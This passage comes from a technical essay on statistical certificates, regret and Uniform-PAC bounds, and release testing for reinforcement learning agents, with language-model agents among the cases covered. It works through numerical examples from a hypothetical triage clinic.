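episodes, for every ε at once and ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound for any algorithm, and ORLC was the first algorithm with a PAC bound of this quality. For the triage clinic, with S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5, the two terms are 1,000/ε² and 50,000/ε.

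| Certificate wider than | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 104,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.02 | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 15,000,000 |

Theorists call the second term lower-order because it grows more slowly than the first as ε shrinks. But at a useful accuracy, such as when a clinic wants to know whether a patient's expected result might be half a point below the best possible, the second term is 25 times the first. The two are equal at ε = 1/(SH) = 0.02, which is 0.4% of the clinic's scale, and the optimal rate describes the algorithm only for smaller values of ε.

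The omitted constants matter even more. The margin in the version of ORLC that Dann and colleagues print in the main text is

ψ = (1 + √12·σ)·φ + 45·S·H²·φ² + (1/H)·D

Here σ is the standard deviation of the next state's upper value, and D is the average width of the interval at the next state. For the clinic at δ = 0.05, φ² is about 0.52·(1.4 ln ln n + 12.7)/n after n trials. The middle term is then 11,250·φ², which stays above 1 until the assistant has tried an action in a state about 94,000 times. While the margin exceeds 1 everywhere, each lower value is 0 and each upper value equals its cap. If the trials were spread evenly over the 40 combinations of state and action, the first 750,000 patients would all get the certificate from 0 to 5. The definition was meant to exclude this trivial certificate, but the theorem's constants are large enough to permit it.

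Under the same even spread, the certificates would narrow to 0.5 only after about 34 million patients. An agent that concentrates on a few good actions would need fewer patients, but still millions.

The appendix has a second version of ORLC with the same theoretical guarantee. It uses separate margins for the upper and lower values and takes the smallest of several valid formulas for each. With the trials spread evenly, its certificates would reach a width of 0.5 after at most about 300,000 patients, a hundredfold improvement that does not appear in the theorem's rate. Such rates are therefore a poor guide to which algorithm to use, and an operator would do better to calculate the widths from the actual formulas before choosing.

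Certificates have a practical advantage over regret bounds because it is easier to see when they are loose. A regret bound with huge constants looks impressive until someone calculates its value, but with a loose certificate, the clinic sees an interval from 0 to 5 before treating each patient.

### Patients who differ

ORLC treats all patients in the same state alike. The second algorithm, ORLC-SI, takes side information into account, such as a patient's age and medical history. Before each episode it receives a context, a list of numbers x, and it assumes that the expected reward of each action in each state is a weighted sum of those numbers:

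r(s,a) = x_1·θ_1 + x_2·θ_2 + … + x_d·θ_d

The weights θ are unknown and differ between state-action pairs. ORLC-SI makes the same assumption about the transition probabilities and estimates all the weights by least squares. Planning then works as in ORLC, except that the margins depend on how well past contexts cover the current one. If a clinic has treated mostly adults, the certificates for its first infants are wide even in states where the assistant has seen thousands of patients.

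ORLC-SI has only a cumulative IPOC bound, of order d·√(S³AH⁴T), where d is the total number of context numbers for rewards and transitions. If the context is constant, ORLC-SI and ORLC solve the same problem, but the leading term of ORLC-SI's bound is S × H times as large as ORLC's, which is 50 times as large for the clinic.

Dann and colleagues show with an example that a mistake bound is impossible for this algorithm. Two kinds of patient, A and B, alternate. Action 1 is better for A by ε, and action 2 is better for B by ε. Suppose the assistant has learned this and uses action 2 only on B. The margin for action 2 contains the logarithm of a quantity that grows with every use of that action, on either kind of patient, so using it on B slowly widens the margin for A. As with UCBVI, the assistant returns to action 2, the wrong action for A, infinitely often, each time with a certificate of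 at least ε. These returns become ever rarer, so the sum of the certificates can still grow more slowly than T. The intervals of UBEV solve the problem for tables, but Dann and colleagues expect that contexts would need entirely different confidence sets.

### A simulated change in the population

The main experiment tested whether the certificates reveal a sudden drop in performance. Dann and colleagues ran a refined version of ORLC-SI on a simulated task with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode. The rewards depended on a context of ten numbers. For the first 2 million episodes, four of these were nearly always close to zero. The distribution then changed so that all ten were equally common, and the run continued for another 2 million episodes. A call centre might see a similar change if it suddenly got many calls about a regional outage.

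The true optimality gap, which the simulator can compute, jumped at the change. The certificates also jumped, and their correlation with the true gap was 0.94 over the run.

That is encouraging, but correlation ignores scale. Certificates ten times as large as the gaps could have a correlation of 1 with them. Both series also decline as the agent learns and spike when the population changes, which accounts for some of the correlation. A second experiment, with one state, one decision per episode, 40 actions and 8 million episodes, is more informative about the size of the certificates. The correlation was 0.88, but when the certificate exceeded 0.2, the gap did too in just over 42% of cases. An operator who intervened whenever the certificate exceeded 0.2 would therefore have responded to false alarms more than half the time. As long as the certificates are valid, the operator would not miss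 a gap above 0.2, because the certificate would also be above 0.2.

In a third simulation, ORLC chose among 100 actions with no context, and its performance dipped whenever it went back to an inferior action to gather data. The certificates widened for those dips. A simpler warning system that only measured how unusual each context is would probably have caught the change in the first experiment, but it would have missed these dips because every episode looked the same.

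All of these tasks satisfied the algorithms' assumptions exactly. In the main experiment, only the mix of contexts changed, while the weights that link contexts to rewards stayed the same. ORLC-SI's guarantee covers any sequence of contexts, even one chosen by an adversary, but not a change in the weights.

### Tighter and more general results since 2019

The bulky second term has since shrunk. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs*, analysed a version of ORLC that produces its first certificate of width ε or less within about

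SAH²/ε² + SAŜH²/ε

episodes, where Ŝ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Even if all ten states can follow, the second term for the clinic at ε = 0.5 falls from 100,000 to 20,000. If only two can, it is 4,000, the same as the first term. The underlying IPOC bound is cumulative, so it limits the wait for the first narrow certificate and not the number of wide ones that may follow.

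That paper is mainly about side observations, which let an agent learn about actions it did not take. For example, a robot that moves one square north might see what the same move would have done from neighbouring squares. The bounds then replace SA with M, the size of the largest set of state-action pairs whose observation links contain no loop. M can be far smaller than SA. If the clinic knew that its ten states formed five pairs with identical behaviour, M would be 20 instead of 40.

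The same researchers also use certificates to direct learning. Suppose an agent has to learn several tasks that share the same dynamics, and it knows the rewards of all but one. In each episode it works on the task with the widest certificate. Once that certificate's width is below ε, all the others are too, so the agent can stop. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of episodes does not grow with the number of tasks. In another of their algorithms, the agent stops practising a task once the upper end of its certificate is at most twice the lower end, which proves that its policy achieves at least half the best possible return.

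A certificate reveals a dip but doesn't prevent it. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that eventually stop having large dips. Its criterion requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every round t stays below a function fixed in advance, ideally one that falls like 1/√t. The bound on the gap for the millionth patient is therefore known before the first one arrives. This criterion is stronger than a Uniform-PAC bound, which allows very bad episodes however late they occur, as long as there are few of them.

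Elimination algorithms meet the criterion in bandits because they discard an action for good once the data show that it is inferior. Optimistic algorithms do not meet it at the best rate. Liu and colleagues prove that a well-known optimistic algorithm, lil'UCB, can choose the worse of two actions in a late round t when the gap between them is still of order t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that gap is about 0.03 after a million rounds, compared with 0.001 for elimination. An optimistic agent with valid certificates must issue a wide one in such a round, so its certificates may not narrow steadily.

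For tasks with several steps, Liu and colleagues give an elimination algorithm whose gap in episode t is at most of order √(S³AH⁵/t). With constants and logarithms omitted, the bound for the clinic is uninformative until after about 500,000 patients and falls to 0.5 after 50 million. The algorithm also has to go through every deterministic policy, and the clinic has 10³⁰ of them, so nobody could run it there.

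Results for larger models do not necessarily include a return certificate. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) computes upper and lower values for broad classes of models, assuming the class contains the true model. But the lower value bounds the return of the best policy, which may not be the one in use. If the lower value is 3, the clinic knows that some policy has a return of at least 3, but its current policy might have a return of 1.

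### The average and the bad outcomes

All these certificates concern the return. A policy that always collects 4 could therefore receive the same certificate as one that collects 5 for four patients out of five and 0 for the fifth, since both average 4. Dann and colleagues chose the return because it is the standard objective, and because chance in the environment generally makes it impossible to predict the sum of rewards in an individual episode accurately.

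A return certificate does limit bad outcomes to some extent, because no sum can exceed 5. If the return is at least l, the probability p of a sum of x or less satisfies

p ≤ (5 − l)/(5 − x)

The certificate from the start of this section gives l = 3.1, so up to 47.5% of such patients could end with a sum of 1 or less. If l were 4.9, the limit would be 2.5%. This method therefore gives a meaningful guarantee about a policy's worst cases only if the policy is nearly perfect on average.

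The usual measure of such cases is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. In the example above, it is 4 for the first policy and 0 for the second. Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for CVaR as future work, but most later results on CVaR address other questions. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, apply optimism to CVaR by shifting probability from the low end of the estimated distribution of outcomes to the high end. Their convergence result is asymptotic, so it does not bound the return of any particular episode. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a regret bound for a broad class of objectives that includes CVaR, but a regret bound does not identify which episodes are bad. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation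 and Human Feedback* (2023) constructs an optimistic upper bound on value for a step-by-step version of CVaR, but a certificate would also need a lower bound on the value of the policy in use.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) computes certified lower bounds on a risk-sensitive measure for a policy whose observations an adversary may distort. It estimates them from many independent runs of the same policy. An agent that changes its policy after every episode would therefore have to be frozen for each test, which was the clinic's original problem with its assistant. There seems to be no practical tail-risk certificate yet for an agent that is still learning.

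For a problem as small as the clinic, the older argument that covers all policies at once yields a crude certificate of this kind. If each grade is either 0 or 1 and the state includes the running total of grades, the clinic can use the empirical model to estimate the probability that the current policy ends with a total of 1 or less. The error in the model's probabilities limits how far off this estimate can be. After ten million patients, spread evenly over states and actions, that limit is about 6 percentage points. If the estimate is 2%, the clinic can certify only that the true probability is at most about 8%.

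## Large state spaces, wrong models and changing environments

The bounds so far depend on S, the number of states, and the clinic's assistant had only ten. If it instead records 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and it will rarely see the same one twice. If the dynamics may differ between steps, the optimal rate for a table of states, SAH³/ε², comes to 5 × 10¹³ patients at ε = 0.1. The assistant therefore has to generalise, using what it learned from some patients to predict results for others. This requires an assumption about how patients resemble one another, and the guarantee can fail if that assumption is false.

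### Features instead of states

The simplest assumption is that everything depends on a short list of features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study environments called linear MDPs. The designer supplies d numbers φ_1(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a) that describe each state and action. Expected rewards and transition probabilities must both be weighted sums of these numbers:

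r(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) · θ_i and P(s'|s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) · μ_i(s')

The weights θ_i and μ_i(s') are unknown and may differ between steps. ORLC-SI also used weighted sums, but with separate weights for every state-action pair, so it still needed a table of states.

If V(s') is the expected reward still to come from the next state, the value of an action is

r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s') = Σ φ_i(s,a) · [ θ_i + Σ μ_i(s') · V(s') ]

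The term in square brackets is the same for every state and action, so the agent only has to estimate d numbers per step, however many states there are.

The algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards through the episode like UCBVI. At each step it fits the d numbers by least squares and adds a bonus of β/√m, where m is the effective number of past trials with similar features. The bonus can be small even for a patient whose exact record is new, if the assistant has treated many similar patients.

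Regret over T episodes is of order √(d³H⁴T), so the average gap falls below ε after about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. Neither S nor A appears in this rate. If the clinic uses the 30 facts and a constant as features for each of its four actions, d is 124 and the rate gives about 120 billion patients. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves the regret to d√(H³T), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The average gap then falls below ε after about d²H³/ε² episodes, or about 190 million patients.

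Features don't help in a small problem. A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature per state-action pair, so the original clinic has d = 40. The rate d³H⁴/ε² then gives 4 billion patients, compared with 500,000 for the tabular rate.

### Bellman rank and Bellman-Eluder dimension

For models that are not linear, the designer can supply a class of candidate functions, each assigning a value to every action in every state. The agent can check a candidate's consistency by comparing its value for an action with the expected reward plus the candidate's own best value in the next state. The difference is called the Bellman error, and it is zero everywhere for the true optimal value function.

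The Bellman rank is the rank of a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each policy. Each cell contains the candidate's average Bellman error in the situations that the policy reaches. The rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be computed as weighted sums. If the rank is 5, a candidate with zero average error under five suitable policies has zero average error under every policy. The agent can then rule out wrong candidates with a few policies, without visiting most states.

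*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) analyses an algorithm called OLIVE that does this. OLIVE runs the policy of the most optimistic remaining candidate, measures the Bellman errors and discards candidates whose errors are too large. It requires realizability, which here means the class contains the optimal value function. It finds a good policy within a polynomial number of episodes but has no regret bound that grows more slowly than T. Finding the most optimistic candidate can also be NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

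The same paper introduces a broader measure, the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which builds on the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the learner can't reliably predict the value at each input from the earlier ones, because two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ on the next. For weighted sums of d features, it is about d. The Bellman-Eluder dimension applies this idea to average Bellman errors. It is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which, under each policy, some candidate has a large error despite having only small errors under the earlier policies.

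A second algorithm, GOLF, has regret of order H√(D·T·ln N) when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. D is the Bellman-Eluder dimension, and N is the number of candidates or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate them all. GOLF requires both realizability and completeness, which means that for every candidate at the next step, the class must contain the function that gives the expected sum of the reward and that candidate's best value in the next state.

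Completeness helps the agent tell a candidate's errors from noise. When the next state is random, even a perfect candidate predicts individual outcomes badly, so GOLF compares each candidate's squared error with the smallest squared error any function in the class achieves on the same outcomes. This comparison is reliable only if the class contains the correct prediction.

*An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in reinforcement learning, calls completeness a strange assumption because adding a single function to the function class can break it. Adding functions never breaks realizability, so a developer who switches to a larger neural network may gain realizability but lose completeness. It is an open problem whether an agent that learns value functions online needs completeness.

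Dropping realizability as well can mean that an agent needs a very large number of trials. The post describes a binary tree with a reward hidden at one of its leaves. A tree with 20 steps has about a million leaves, and an agent may have to try a large share of them to find the reward, even though each candidate policy is just a list of 20 moves.

### Which of these settings have Uniform-PAC bounds

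According to *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021), the standard algorithm for linear bandits is not Uniform-PAC because its margins contain a logarithm that keeps growing. The logarithm in ORLC-SI's margins also kept growing for patients A and B.

The solution sorts past observations into levels. An observation enters level l only if the agent's uncertainty about it, given the data already there, exceeds 2^(−l). Each added observation reduces the uncertainty, so the level stops growing after roughly d·l·4^l observations in the bandit case. Its margin depends on l, not on the time. The agent computes an upper value from each level and uses the lowest. This gives a Uniform-PAC bound of d²/ε² for linear bandits whose contexts change, which covers the example of patients A and B. FLUTE, the algorithm for linear MDPs, has a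 bound of d³H⁵/ε², but it computes no lower values and so doesn't provide a return certificate.

Wu, He and Gu (2023) extend the levels to nonlinear models in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*. They write that all earlier work on general function classes gave only regret or PAC bounds.

| Setting | Main assumption | Uniform-PAC result |
|---|---|---|
| Table of states | Every state fits in the table | Yes, UBEV and ORLC |
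| Linear MDP | Rewards and transitions linear in known features | Yes, FLUTE |
| Low eluder dimension | The true reward function (bandits) or transition model belongs to a known class | Yes, for nonlinear bandits and model-based learning |
| Low Bellman rank | Realizability | None by 2023 |
| Low Bellman-Eluder dimension | Realizability, and completeness for GOLF | None by 2023 |

Steier still lists Uniform-PAC bounds for over-parameterised models, which include most neural networks, as an open problem. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* gives a different guarantee, on the policies late in a run, for general function classes. This guarantee depends on the eluder dimension and the size of the class instead of the number of states. However, its condition on the class must hold for every bounded value function, whereas completeness concerns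 only the functions in the class.

### When realizability fails

Real environments are rarely exactly linear. Jin, Wang and colleagues also analyse the case in which the true rewards and transition probabilities differ from a linear model by up to ζ. This error adds about ζdH² per episode to the regret bound for LSVI-UCB. More data does not reduce this amount, so the bound on total regret grows in proportion to T.

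With ten features and ζ = 0.01, the extra term for the clinic is 2.5 per patient, half of the scale. Reducing it to 0.1 would require the model to be accurate to within 0.0004 in every state. These are upper limits that omit constants and logarithms, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

A one-step example shows how such a loss arises. Suppose ordering a test gives an average reward of 0.8 for adults and 0.4 for infants, while asking a further question gives 0.6 for everyone. One patient in ten is an infant, and the assistant's model has no feature for age. Ordering a test therefore appears to give 0.76 for every patient, so the assistant orders one for infants too. It loses an average of 0.2 per infant, or about 20,000 over a million patients and 200,000 over ten million.

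After 10,000 tests, the 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0.75 to 0.77, which excludes the true averages for both adults and infants. More data only narrows the interval. A certificate built from it would give an upper bound of about 0.03 on an infant's gap, when the true gap is 0.2. The assistant also has no reason to explore, because the intervals for both actions are narrow.

LSVI-UCB's theorem keeps the intervals valid by adding an amount that depends on ζ to the bonus, so the operator must know ζ in advance. In the example, adding 0.36 would make the intervals valid for infants, but a clinic that knew this figure would already know that its model was wrong about them.

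Steier recommends that the developer fit value functions to episodes with random actions and test whether the Bellman errors on held-out episodes grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate. This check is worth doing, but an average can hide large errors in a small group. If each grade is 0 or 1, leaving out age raises the mean squared error only from 0.168 to 0.182, and the clinic doesn't know that 0.168 was possible.

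### A drop from 0.9 to 0.5

A model that was correct can become wrong when the environment changes. ORLC-SI's certificates widened for unfamiliar patients, but they may not widen if an action stops working for patients who look the same as before.

Suppose ordering a test has earned an average of 0.9 over 10,000 patients. Then the laboratory changes its procedure, and the true average falls to 0.5 without anyone telling the clinic. After 100 more patients, the average of all the data is about

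(10,000 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5) / 10,100 = 0.896

The half-width is 0.014, so the naive 95% interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91. At this rate, the interval would include 0.5 only after another 8.7 million patients. The many old observations make the interval narrow and keep its centre near the old value.

The assistant also makes worse choices. If asking a further question reliably earns 0.7, an optimistic assistant that pools all its data keeps ordering tests for about 11,000 patients after the drop. It loses 0.2 on each patient, or about 2,200 in total.

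Three common methods limit the influence of old data. A window keeps only the latest w observations. Discounting multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ below 1 each time a new one arrives. A restart deletes all the data, either on a schedule or when a test detects a change.

| Method | Interval before the drop | Interval 100 patients after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
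| Window of 1,000 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Window of 100 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.98 | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Restart exactly at the drop | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.36 to 0.64 |

A short window makes the interval wider than it needs to be while nothing is changing. With 100 observations the half-width is 0.14, ten times that of the full data. Discounting with γ = 0.98 widens the interval by about the same amount, because the effective number of observations is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 99.

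A restart seems better in the table because it is timed perfectly. In practice, the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 just after every restart, including the unnecessary ones. A badly timed schedule also keeps old data. If the last restart came 500 patients before the drop, then 100 patients after the drop the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.89.

None of these methods gives a valid interval immediately after the drop. The interval excludes 0.5 for about the first 65 patients with a window of 100, and for about the first 890 with a window of 1,000. Forgetting also leaves the agent with no data on any action it has not tried within the window, so it must retry such actions from time to time or miss any improvement in them.

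### Regret under a variation budget

Theorists prove guarantees for changing environments by assuming a limit on the total change. The variation budget V is the largest change in any expected reward or transition distribution from one episode to the next, summed over all episodes. If one expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0.5, that uses 0.4 of the budget, whether the drop is sudden or gradual. The guarantees bound dynamic regret, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode's environment.

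In a bandit, one can see how the budget affects regret by choosing a window of w rounds. Estimates from w observations have an error of about 1/√w due to chance. The environment changes by V/T per round on average, so old data in the window adds an error of about wV/T. Over T rounds, the total loss is of order

T/√w + wV

The two terms are equal when w = (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For a million patients and V = 10, ignoring constants, the best window is about 2,150 patients and the regret is about 21,500. If V is 1,000, which is an average change of 0.001 per patient, the window shrinks to 100 patients and the regret rises to 100,000. If V grows in proportion to T, the regret does too.

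A few abrupt changes cause less regret than steady drift. If T rounds divide into J equal stretches without changes, an agent that restarts at the beginning of each stretch has regret of about J · √(T/J) = √(JT). For ten stretches in a million rounds, that is about 3,200.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the variation budget V. One algorithm in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) makes the same assumption and uses V to set its number of restarts, while a second version adapts to an unknown budget during the run. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) converts algorithms for fixed environments into ones for changing environments. In most of the cases it covers, the regret is of the optimal order, the smaller of √(JT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), even though the agent knows neither J nor V. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under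 General Function Approximation* (2023) covers general function classes and includes a local variation budget in the bonus. It suggests a way to handle an unknown budget but leaves the proof to future work.

These theorems limit total regret, so they allow an agent to discover a change by performing badly for a while. A certificate for the next patient cannot work this way, because past data cannot rule out that the laboratory changed its procedure this morning. The clinic needs a limit, from outside the data, on how much can change between one patient and the next. Some gates on released outputs add a similar allowance for drift. A Uniform-PAC bound is also impossible if large, unpredictable changes never stop, because the agent then makes infinitely many large mistakes.

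### What this means for deep networks and language models

Most agents in use today rely on deep networks, and the theorems apply to them only if the networks satisfy assumptions that are hard to check. Steier warns that applying a bound for linear MDPs to arbitrary deep-network features violates realizability and can create misleading confidence. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes approximate realizability as conceivable for very large networks. Even then, a small approximation error ζ remains, so the bound on total regret can still grow in proportion to T.

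Theory exists for some methods used to train language models. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses the Bellman-Eluder dimension to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Calculating a numerical guarantee for a particular language model from such a result would require a useful bound on the dimension of its function class.

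*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that only a few papers combining language models with bandits prove strong regret guarantees, particularly for changing or adversarial environments. Some methods use a language model's prior knowledge to reduce exploration, but their bounds depend heavily on how accurate that knowledge is.

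Most of the evidence on language-model agents therefore comes from experiments. In a simulated bandit, researchers know the best action and can calculate regret exactly. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gives language models three actions and divides their regret by the largest possible regret, so 0 means always choosing the best action and 1 means always choosing the worst. It concludes that the meanings a model associates with the actions bias its exploration. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model an invented history in which it had already chosen the action whose meaning it favoured, then measured how often it tried a different action next. Swapping the names of the actions would not change UCB's choices, because UCB uses only the rewards and the number of trials.

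*DORA Explorer* (2026) compares language models with UCB and other standard bandit algorithms. It reports both regret and the fraction of runs that never select the best action in their second half. This fraction helps identify failures that an average can hide. The greedy agent from the earlier two-action example gets stuck on the worse action in a quarter of its runs, yet its average loss over all runs is only about 0.06 per round.

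Agents that work with other agents face a similar problem, because they must learn which others give useful answers. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) measures regret against the best peer to ask in each round, a form of dynamic regret.

Longer tasks are closer to real use. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and several smaller open models on simulated household chores, science experiments and crafting tasks. It reports that current models explore poorly and that training aimed at exploration improves their performance. Results like these may not hold for newer models, and they don't bound regret on tasks outside the test. Even on the same task, an agent that never gets stuck in 20 independent runs could have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

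An operator can still prove a guarantee for part of the system. Suppose the clinic uses a language model with frozen weights and writes four fixed prompts. UCB can choose a prompt for each patient, and the bandit bound of about 2,100 after 10,000 patients applies if patients are independent and each prompt's average reward stays the same. The bound compares the system with the best of the four prompts, which may be poor. If the model also has a memory that grows with every patient, the average rewards can drift, so the bound no longer applies.

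## Statistical tests on updates and on released outputs

The clinic can check whether even the best of its four prompts is reliable enough for patients by testing only the assistant's results. These tests require no assumptions about states, features or the learning algorithm, so they work for a language model as well as for a table of ten states. The clinic can freeze each update and test it before release, or let the assistant keep changing and monitor the outputs it releases.

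### Fresh episodes for every update

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. Counting only safety violations would not be enough, because a policy could avoid them by ending every episode immediately.

If the episodes are independent and the policy stays frozen, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate at which so few failures would have had a probability of only δ. When there are no failures in N episodes, the bound p satisfies

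(1 − p)^N = δ

For p = 5% and δ = 10%, this gives N = ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 = 44.9. The clinic can certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence after 45 episodes without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs 77 episodes, and one that allows two needs 105. The clinic has to choose the test in advance, because if it starts with 45 episodes and extends the test whenever it sees a failure, the confidence drops below 90%.

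The same 45 episodes provide much less information about the return. For returns between 0 and 5, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound 5 · √(ln 10 / 90) = 0.80 below the observed average.

A short test also rejects many good versions. An assistant that fails with 2% of patients has only a 40% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure.

### Error budgets across updates

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version passes by luck. A version with a failure rate of exactly 5% has about a 10% chance of passing the 45-episode test. If the clinic tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

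To keep the total error probability at δ, the clinic can give the j-th update a share of

δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to at most δ however many updates there are. The table shows how many failure-free episodes are required for a 5% limit and a total δ of 10%. The last row covers a year of releases every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports for Composer.

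| Update | Failure-free episodes needed | Chance that a version failing 2% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 55 | 33% |
| 10th | 145 | 5% |
| 100th | 235 | 0.9% |
| 1,750th | 346 | 0.09% |

The tests grow slowly, because each tenfold increase in j adds only about 90 episodes, but hardly any good version would pass the later ones. The clinic would have to allow some failures. At the tenth update, a test that allows them and still gives a version with a 2% failure rate a good chance of passing takes several hundred episodes.

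In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) test their hypotheses in a fixed order, which avoids dividing the error budget. Each test uses the full δ, and the procedure stops permanently at the first failed test. The clinic would need 45 episodes to test each update. The first unsafe version would have at most a 10% chance of passing, and if it failed, no later version would be tested. But good versions can fail too. If every version failed in 2% of episodes, the clinic would usually have to stop updating within the first two tests.

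Haroon and Fleming use this procedure to limit the share of unsafe examples in a training set. They say that they certify only the training set, not the policy trained on it, so a clinic using their method would still need to test the policy.

### Old episodes with new weights

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from episodes that another policy generated, so no patient has to meet the new policy first. The standard method is importance weighting. For each action in a past episode, the clinic divides the probability that the new policy would take it by the probability that the old policy did. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight:

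w = [π_new(a_1|s_1)/π_old(a_1|s_1)] × … × [π_new(a_H|s_H)/π_old(a_H|s_H)]

The patient's responses have the same probability under both policies, so those probabilities cancel out. Multiplying each episode's sum of rewards by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. The clinic must have recorded the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

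However, the ratios multiply across the steps of an episode. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a ten-step episode, the episode's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A few such episodes can dominate the average, while most of the others have almost no effect on it.

The clinic's episodes have only five steps, but ratios of up to 2 still give weights of up to 2⁵ = 32. A weighted sum can then be anywhere from 0 to 160 instead of 0 to 5, and the half-width for 1,000 patients rises from 0.21 to 6.9. Getting back to 0.21 would take 32² = 1,024 times as many patients, or about a million. If no ratio exceeds 1.1, the largest weight is 1.61 and the half-width is 0.35.

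Choosing actions at random does not solve this. If the old policy picked each of the four actions with probability 1/4 and the new policy is deterministic, an episode has a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024 if all five actions match the new policy's choices and 0 otherwise. The clinic can expect about one match in 1,000 episodes. The problem is worse for language models if each token counts as a step. A ratio of 1.02 per token gives a 500-token answer a weight of about 20,000.

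One remedy is to cap the weights at a limit chosen in advance. Since rewards are never negative, a cap can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the return stays valid. However, the bound may fall far below the true return if the cap affects many episodes.

High-confidence policy improvement turns these estimates into a release rule. The clinic splits its past episodes into two parts. The learner uses the first part to propose a new policy, and the clinic uses the second to compute a lower bound on that policy's return. It releases the new policy only if the bound is higher than the current policy's return. The split prevents the bias that raised the estimate from 2.5 to 3.0 when the clinic first tried to reuse its data.

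With ratios of up to 1.1 and 1,000 patients in the second part, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.31 below the estimate. To pass, a candidate must therefore have an estimated return at least 0.31 higher than the current policy's. Bounds that use the observed variance can reduce this margin. Even then, the rule works best for small changes, which are the least likely to improve the return much.

### PAC-Bayes certificates for trained controllers

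A PAC-Bayes bound lets the same data serve for both learning and certification, at a price that depends on how much was learned. The learner outputs a probability distribution ρ over predictors or policies instead of a single one. The developer fixes another distribution, the prior ρ₀, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

kl(L̂, L) ≤ [ KL(ρ, ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N

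where L̂ is the average loss on N independent examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the expected loss on new ones. KL measures how far ρ has moved from the prior, and kl is the same measure applied to two coins that land heads with probabilities L̂ and L.

A looser but simpler version of the bound is that L exceeds L̂ by at most the square root of half the right-hand side. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.06 if ρ has not moved (KL = 0) and 0.17 if KL is 50. On the clinic's scale from 0 to 5, these margins would be 0.30 and 0.85.

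A good prior therefore matters a great deal. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) obtains one by splitting the data into several parts and using the result from each part as the prior for the next. Each later stage bounds the current loss minus a fraction κ of the previous loss, then adds κ times the previous bound. For example, if κ is 0.5, the first bound is 0.40 and the bound on the difference is 0.05 at each later stage, the next two bounds are 0.25 and 0.175.

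Tasdighi and colleagues applied this to simulated robots that had learned to walk or run. The bound requires independent examples, but the steps of an episode depend on one another, so they froze each trained policy, ran it for several episodes and thinned out the recorded returns. They then fitted probabilistic neural networks to these returns and bounded the networks' loss. The certificates were tighter with more stages and with more skilled policies. They consider the results tight enough for practical use, but each certificate applies only to the frozen policy.

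### Why simulated episodes cannot replace real ones

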